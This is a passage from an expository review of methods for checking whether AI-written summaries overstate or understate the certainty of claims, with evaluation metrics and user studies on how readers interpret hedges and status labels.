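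In one case study, James and colleagues reworded a claim from a paper and kept the paper's evidence the same. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained only experiments, while a version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The system detected a measured claim presented as proven, but one paper is not enough to establish how reliably it does so.

Searching a summary for strong verbs would be a poor substitute for checking it against its sources. Across the dataset, claims with higher overstatement scores contained more words such as "will" and "fully", but slightly fewer words such as "show" and "demonstrate".

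### Asking about certainty directly

A checker can also ask separate questions about certainty. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model generate 30 questions for checking summaries, six of them under the heading "certainty calibration". In shortened form, they ask whether the summary:

- presents a tentative claim as certain
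- adds confidence that the source lacks, with words such as "proves"
- keeps the source's probabilities
- drops hedges such as "may"
- attributes claims to the same people and studies
- turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact

The list also includes questions about whether the summary presents a planned event as one that has already happened and whether it omits an important condition. An LLM judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. A small network trained on human-labelled examples turns the average score for each group of questions into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

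This method was right 74.9% of the time on news summaries in eight languages, counting faithful and unfaithful summaries equally. Asking the same model for a direct verdict gave 70.1%. Most of the gain came from the questions, because the judge still reached 74.3% when it combined the answers itself. But Sheth and colleagues designed the method to work across languages, and they report no separate accuracy for the certainty questions.

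Anyone who reuses the six questions should keep the answers separate. "Yes" is a bad sign for four of them and a good sign for the other two, so an average could hide a serious problem. Those four check only whether a summary states a claim with more certainty than its source. The rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a separate label for summaries that state a claim more weakly than the source. That label would apply to the summary that said the nurse "may" raise costs.

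### Training a checker on planted errors

InFi-Check trains a model to recognise particular kinds of error. Bai and colleagues started with accurate summaries and used language models to insert errors in nine ways. One way is to state a prediction as a fact, so that "2023 should still reach the $9 billion" in film revenue becomes "2023 reached the $9 billion". Another is to shorten a phrase so that its scope changes, as when "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue".

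For each sentence of a summary, the trained checker quotes the evidence, names the type of error, explains it and proposes a correction. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 91% across six error types and error-free summaries. Training it without the quoted evidence reduced the average to 70%, and training it to give only a label reduced it to 21%.

Bai and colleagues do not report a separate score for predictions turned into facts. They count these as predicate errors, a wider group that also includes wrong relationships between things. The Llama-based checker identified 95% of predicate errors in the study's own test of 519 summaries, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, but the errors in that test were planted by the same methods as those in the training data. On FRANK, a collection of errors that people found in the output of real summarisation systems, the trained checkers identified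 only 28% and 42% of predicate errors, while GPT-4o identified 59%. The FRANK figures are probably too low for every model, because some summaries contained several errors and the models usually named only one. The reversal still suggests that success on planted errors can overstate how well a checker handles natural ones.

### Measuring errors for each label

A test of labelled summaries should report precision and recall for every label. For "predicted", precision is the share of claims with that label that are forecasts, and recall is the share of forecasts that received the label.

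Neither measure shows the direction of the mistakes. For that, the labels need an order, and a reasonable one is unknown, predicted, measured, proven, from the least support to the most. An *upward error* gives a claim too high a label, such as calling a forecast measured. A *downward error* gives it too low a label. A true theorem cannot receive an upward error and an open question cannot receive a downward one, so the rates leave those claims out:

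> upward error rate = (claims labelled too high) / (claims that are not truly proven)

> downward error rate = (claims labelled too low) / (claims that are not truly unknown)

Suppose that people have established the correct labels for 200 claims. This invented *confusion matrix* compares them with the labels that an assistant gave.

| True label | Labelled proven | Labelled measured | Labelled predicted | Labelled unknown | Total |
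|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Measured | 1 | 138 | 1 | 0 | 140 |
| Predicted | 0 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 30 |
| Unknown | 0 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 20 |

The assistant got 172 labels right, for an accuracy of 86%. The results for each label look much less uniform:

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | 9/10 = 90% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Measured | 138/160 = 86% | 138/140 = 99% |
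| Predicted | 14/18 = 78% | 14/30 = 47% |
| Unknown | 11/12 = 92% | 11/20 = 55% |

The assistant labelled half of the forecasts "measured". It made 25 upward errors (1 + 15 + 6 + 3) among the 190 claims that could have one (13%), and three downward errors among 180 claims (2%). Accuracy alone doesn't show this because 70% of the claims are measured, and the assistant labels those very well. A program that labelled everything "measured" would be right 70% of the time while presenting every forecast and open question as a finding.

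Another assistant could also get 172 labels right but make four upward errors and 24 downward ones. Its accuracy would be the same, but its readers would be far less likely to mistake a forecast for a result.

Accuracy can be misleading when few claims are contradicted. In tests by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 81.1% of claims and Qwen3 8B on 80.8%, but Llama found only 39% of the contradicted claims, compared with 80% for Qwen3. Contradicted claims were 7% of the total, so missing most of them barely affected Llama's accuracy.

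The confusion matrix also misses some failures. A claim can keep the right label but lose its "may", so evaluators need to measure how often claims become stronger and how often they become weaker, as Belem and colleagues do. The matrix doesn't count omissions either. To measure those, an evaluator could list the qualifications that a good summary of each source must include, then report the share that the assistant kept.

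### What limits a checker's accuracy

People often disagree about how certain a text sounds, as annotators did in the study by Belem and colleagues, so no checker could match all of them. If two careful readers disagree about whether a summary sounds stronger than its source, the evaluator should record the disagreement instead of treating one reader as wrong. Disagreement about a claim's status may be easier to resolve, since annotators can look for a proof or a date.

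LLM judges may also share the habits of the models they judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges were biased against answers containing hedges. People who judged 100 of the answers cared about correctness and showed no such bias. The models are now old and the task was answering questions, but a judge with this bias could prefer a summary because it had dropped a "may".

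Using several models as judges protects against the quirks of any one model, but not against a bias they all share. In RIGOURATE, removing any one of the eight models changed the average overstatement score by less than 0.02, so no single model dominated the result. But the average would be just as stable if all eight were too lenient towards confident writing.

Bai and colleagues used different models to write and check their summaries, because a model may favour its own text. This is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies can still have learned similar habits. The best way to find out is to have people rate a random sample.

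A faithful summary can repeat a source's overclaim, so the checker needs to judge separately whether the summary matches what the source claims and whether the source's own evidence supports that claim. RIGOURATE makes the second check using only evidence from the paper being checked, so it cannot detect falsified data or a later study that found the opposite.

### What a credible evaluation would report

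A developer who says that an assistant labels claims reliably should publish enough detail for others to judge the statement:

- **The test material.** It should come from several fields and include natural errors as well as planted ones. Some planted errors should remove a hedge and others should add one. Every label needs enough examples, including questions that were truly open on the date of the test.
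- **The human labels.** These should come from independent annotators who have the full source, as in a training corpus. The report should give the checker's agreement with the annotators as well as their agreement with each other.
- **The full confusion matrix.** Readers can then calculate whichever rates matter to them and compare the assistant with a program that labels everything "measured".
- **The uncertainty of each rate.** In the invented example, the recall of 47% for "predicted" rests on only 30 forecasts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 64%.
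- **Errors outside the labels.** These include changed hedges, missing qualifications, claims with no matching passage, and faithful summaries of sources that overclaim.
- **The checker's own errors.** If an LLM judge scored the summaries, the report should name it, include its instructions, and show how often people found that it had missed an upward error or reported one that was not there.

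## Do readers understand and use such labels?

A correct label helps only if readers understand it as the assistant meant it. People respond to signs of uncertainty in an assistant's answers, but different people interpret the same sign differently, and they often rely on the answer anyway. Researchers have studied hedges, confidence ratings, the phrasing of findings and marks for supporting evidence, but none of the experiments described here tested the four status labels.

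### Judging an answer by how it sounds

Without a label, readers have to judge an answer from its wording, and they do this poorly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

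The models' confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75–78% of the time, depending on the model. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more certainty, and also when it was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Details attached to a status label could therefore make a claim more convincing just by adding words.

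Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions. A warning is probably more useful to readers who can check the claim elsewhere.

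### Hedges and reliance

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

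| Result | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | Not asked | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with unhedged AI answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse than those without AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

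The experiment favoured caution because half the AI's answers were wrong. Hedges in a more accurate system's answers could lead people to reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

The label "unknown" should mean that the research field lacks the answer, not just the model, so it matters how participants explained the hedges. In the impersonal group, 51.5% thought that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was hard, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. Only 7.4% blamed the AI's own limits, compared with 20.7% in the first-person group. The impersonal wording helped, but many readers still missed the distinction, so an assistant should say explicitly whether the field or only the model lacks the answer.

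### How broadly people read a finding

A reader can understand that a claim is measured and still apply it to too many people. *Generics in science communication* tested this with 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

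Each participant rated 18 one-sentence findings on five-point scales, including one for how widely the finding applies, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each finding appeared as a generic statement ("statins reduce" heart problems), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

Laypeople interpreted the generic versions more broadly than psychologists did, by 0.32 points, and more broadly than biomedical researchers did, by 0.48 points. Scientists in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. Both models interpreted the generics more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. This matters more if models also write more generics than people do, as *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (2026) found.

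Across all groups, the past tense narrowed the perceived scope of findings by 0.36 points and made them very slightly more credible. The narrowing was about half a point greater for psychologists than for laypeople. An expert may infer from "Advice reduced driving time" that the result comes from one study, while a general reader may need to see "among 412 drivers in one city".

People rated hedged findings 0.14 points less credible than generics. But when asked which form best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. These results may be compatible, because the credibility rating combined "suggests" with "might", and many people disliked "might". One objected that a "might" claim "doesn't need any study at all". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, so a model's preference is a poor guide to what human readers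 want.

### Words, numbers and categories

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 92% for "With high certainty it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from as few as 25 responses. Even so, the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large for two phrases that a model might use interchangeably.

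Readers also disagree about what a single phrase means. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked up to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to give the lowest and highest probability that each of 80 answers implied. For English, the average range ran from 39% to 61%. Some annotators' ranges for the same phrase did not overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as more certain than most other groups did, so translating a hedge word for word could change its strength.

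The IPCC defines its likelihood terms, but a definition helps only readers who know it. An assistant that uses one of these terms could print the range next to it, as in "likely (66–100%)".

Numbers are more precise, but people may not know what they measure. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

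Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or sources, and others had no indicator. The indicators had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers in every format.

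Status labels are categories, like the "high" and "low" confidence labels in that experiment, and readers may bring everyday meanings to them. Someone used to advertisements for "proven" remedies could easily think that a successful trial proves a treatment works. An assistant could avoid this by stating the kind of proof and its assumptions, as in "proved mathematically, assuming that delay increases linearly with traffic".

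### Marks on individual claims

Two experiments came closest to testing status labels, by marking separate claims within an answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults nine search results on topics such as vaccines and inflation. One group of 817 people saw coloured highlights on some statements. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant.

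Highlighting lowered trust in the AI's answers by 0.157 points on a seven-point scale. Trust was 0.338 points lower when people saw only orange highlights than when they saw both orange and green. If people saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all the loss came from the orange-only version. Li and Aral never tested green highlights alone, so their design can't establish their conclusion that showing high confidence also reduces trust.

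People rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether they believed the green statements more than the orange ones. Readers of a labelled summary need to make that distinction. A reader who became equally wary of a theorem and a speculative forecast in the same summary would have misunderstood the labels.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested a more detailed display on 26 researchers. It split an AI's answers into claims and showed which the source papers supported, which they did not, and which claims from the papers the answer left out. Each researcher edited AI-written text once with this display and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. Many found the display helpful but cluttered, and they were working under time pressure, which may have kept them from acting on its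 warnings.

### Objections to labelling

One objection is that readers will ignore labels if there are too many, and the PaperTrail results support it. Li and Aral's participants also spent about five seconds less on each page when it had highlights, perhaps because they relied on the colours instead of reading carefully. A model could use fewer labels by putting the status into the sentence, as in "the office forecast in March 2026 that", and saving separate marks for claims where a mistake would matter. Hiding the details behind a link would also reduce clutter, but participants in the medical experiment clicked a source link for only about a third of the questions. Any condition that changes what a claim means should therefore stay visible.

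**A "measured" label could plausibly make a weak study look authoritative.** Li and Aral found a similar effect with references, which raised trust by 0.091 points. People trusted answers with broken or irrelevant links about as much as those with valid ones. Stating the sample and the strength of the evidence, as in "measured in 12 patients; weak evidence", may help. But longer explanations can also raise confidence, so developers would need to test whether these details make readers more careful or only more confident in the claim.

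Caution can make text less useful, especially if it means withholding answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to discard more than half of its correct answers, because its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. A status label avoids this loss because the reader still gets the claim. It also needn't weaken a well-supported statement, since "the average wait was 22 minutes" is plainly worded and clearly reports a measurement.

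Evidence is mixed on whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the AI, but impersonal ones did not, and neither changed how trustworthy people thought it was. *Generics in science communication* cites a 2020 study by Steijaert and colleagues in which qualifying scientific claims increased trust. Less trust is also the right response to a weak claim. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they could accept a correct answer with a low confidence rating, but a wrong answer with a high rating would seriously damage their trust. An assistant that does not express uncertainty may therefore gain trust at first and lose it later, though these one-session experiments could not test that.

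### What a test of the four labels would ask

Of the four labels, the existing experiments come closest to testing "measured" and "unknown". They do not test whether readers understand that a theorem depends on its assumptions or that a forecast is the judgment of the person who made it. The table lists possible questions for testing this, based on the invented traffic research.

| Label | Closest existing test | Question for readers | Correct answer |
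|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | None: the mathematics questions tested confidence ratings | Does the four-thirds limit hold if delay rises more steeply with traffic? | Not necessarily |
| Measured | Past-tense and "study suggests" wording | Did the trial show that drivers in other cities would save 7%? | No |
| Predicted | None: the confidence ratings were for answers to questions, not forecasts | Has congestion fallen by a fifth? | Not yet known; the office expects it by 2035 if most drivers use the service |
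| Unknown | "It's not clear, but", followed by an answer | Have studies found evidence both for and against lasting savings? | No, nobody has studied it |

A study could give one group a summary with labels, a second group the same summary with each claim's status written into the sentence, and a third group a version with neither. Comparing how many questions about the claims' status each group answers correctly would show which format readers understand best. The study should also ask what readers would do with each claim, because the researchers who used PaperTrail became more wary of the AI's text but still kept it.
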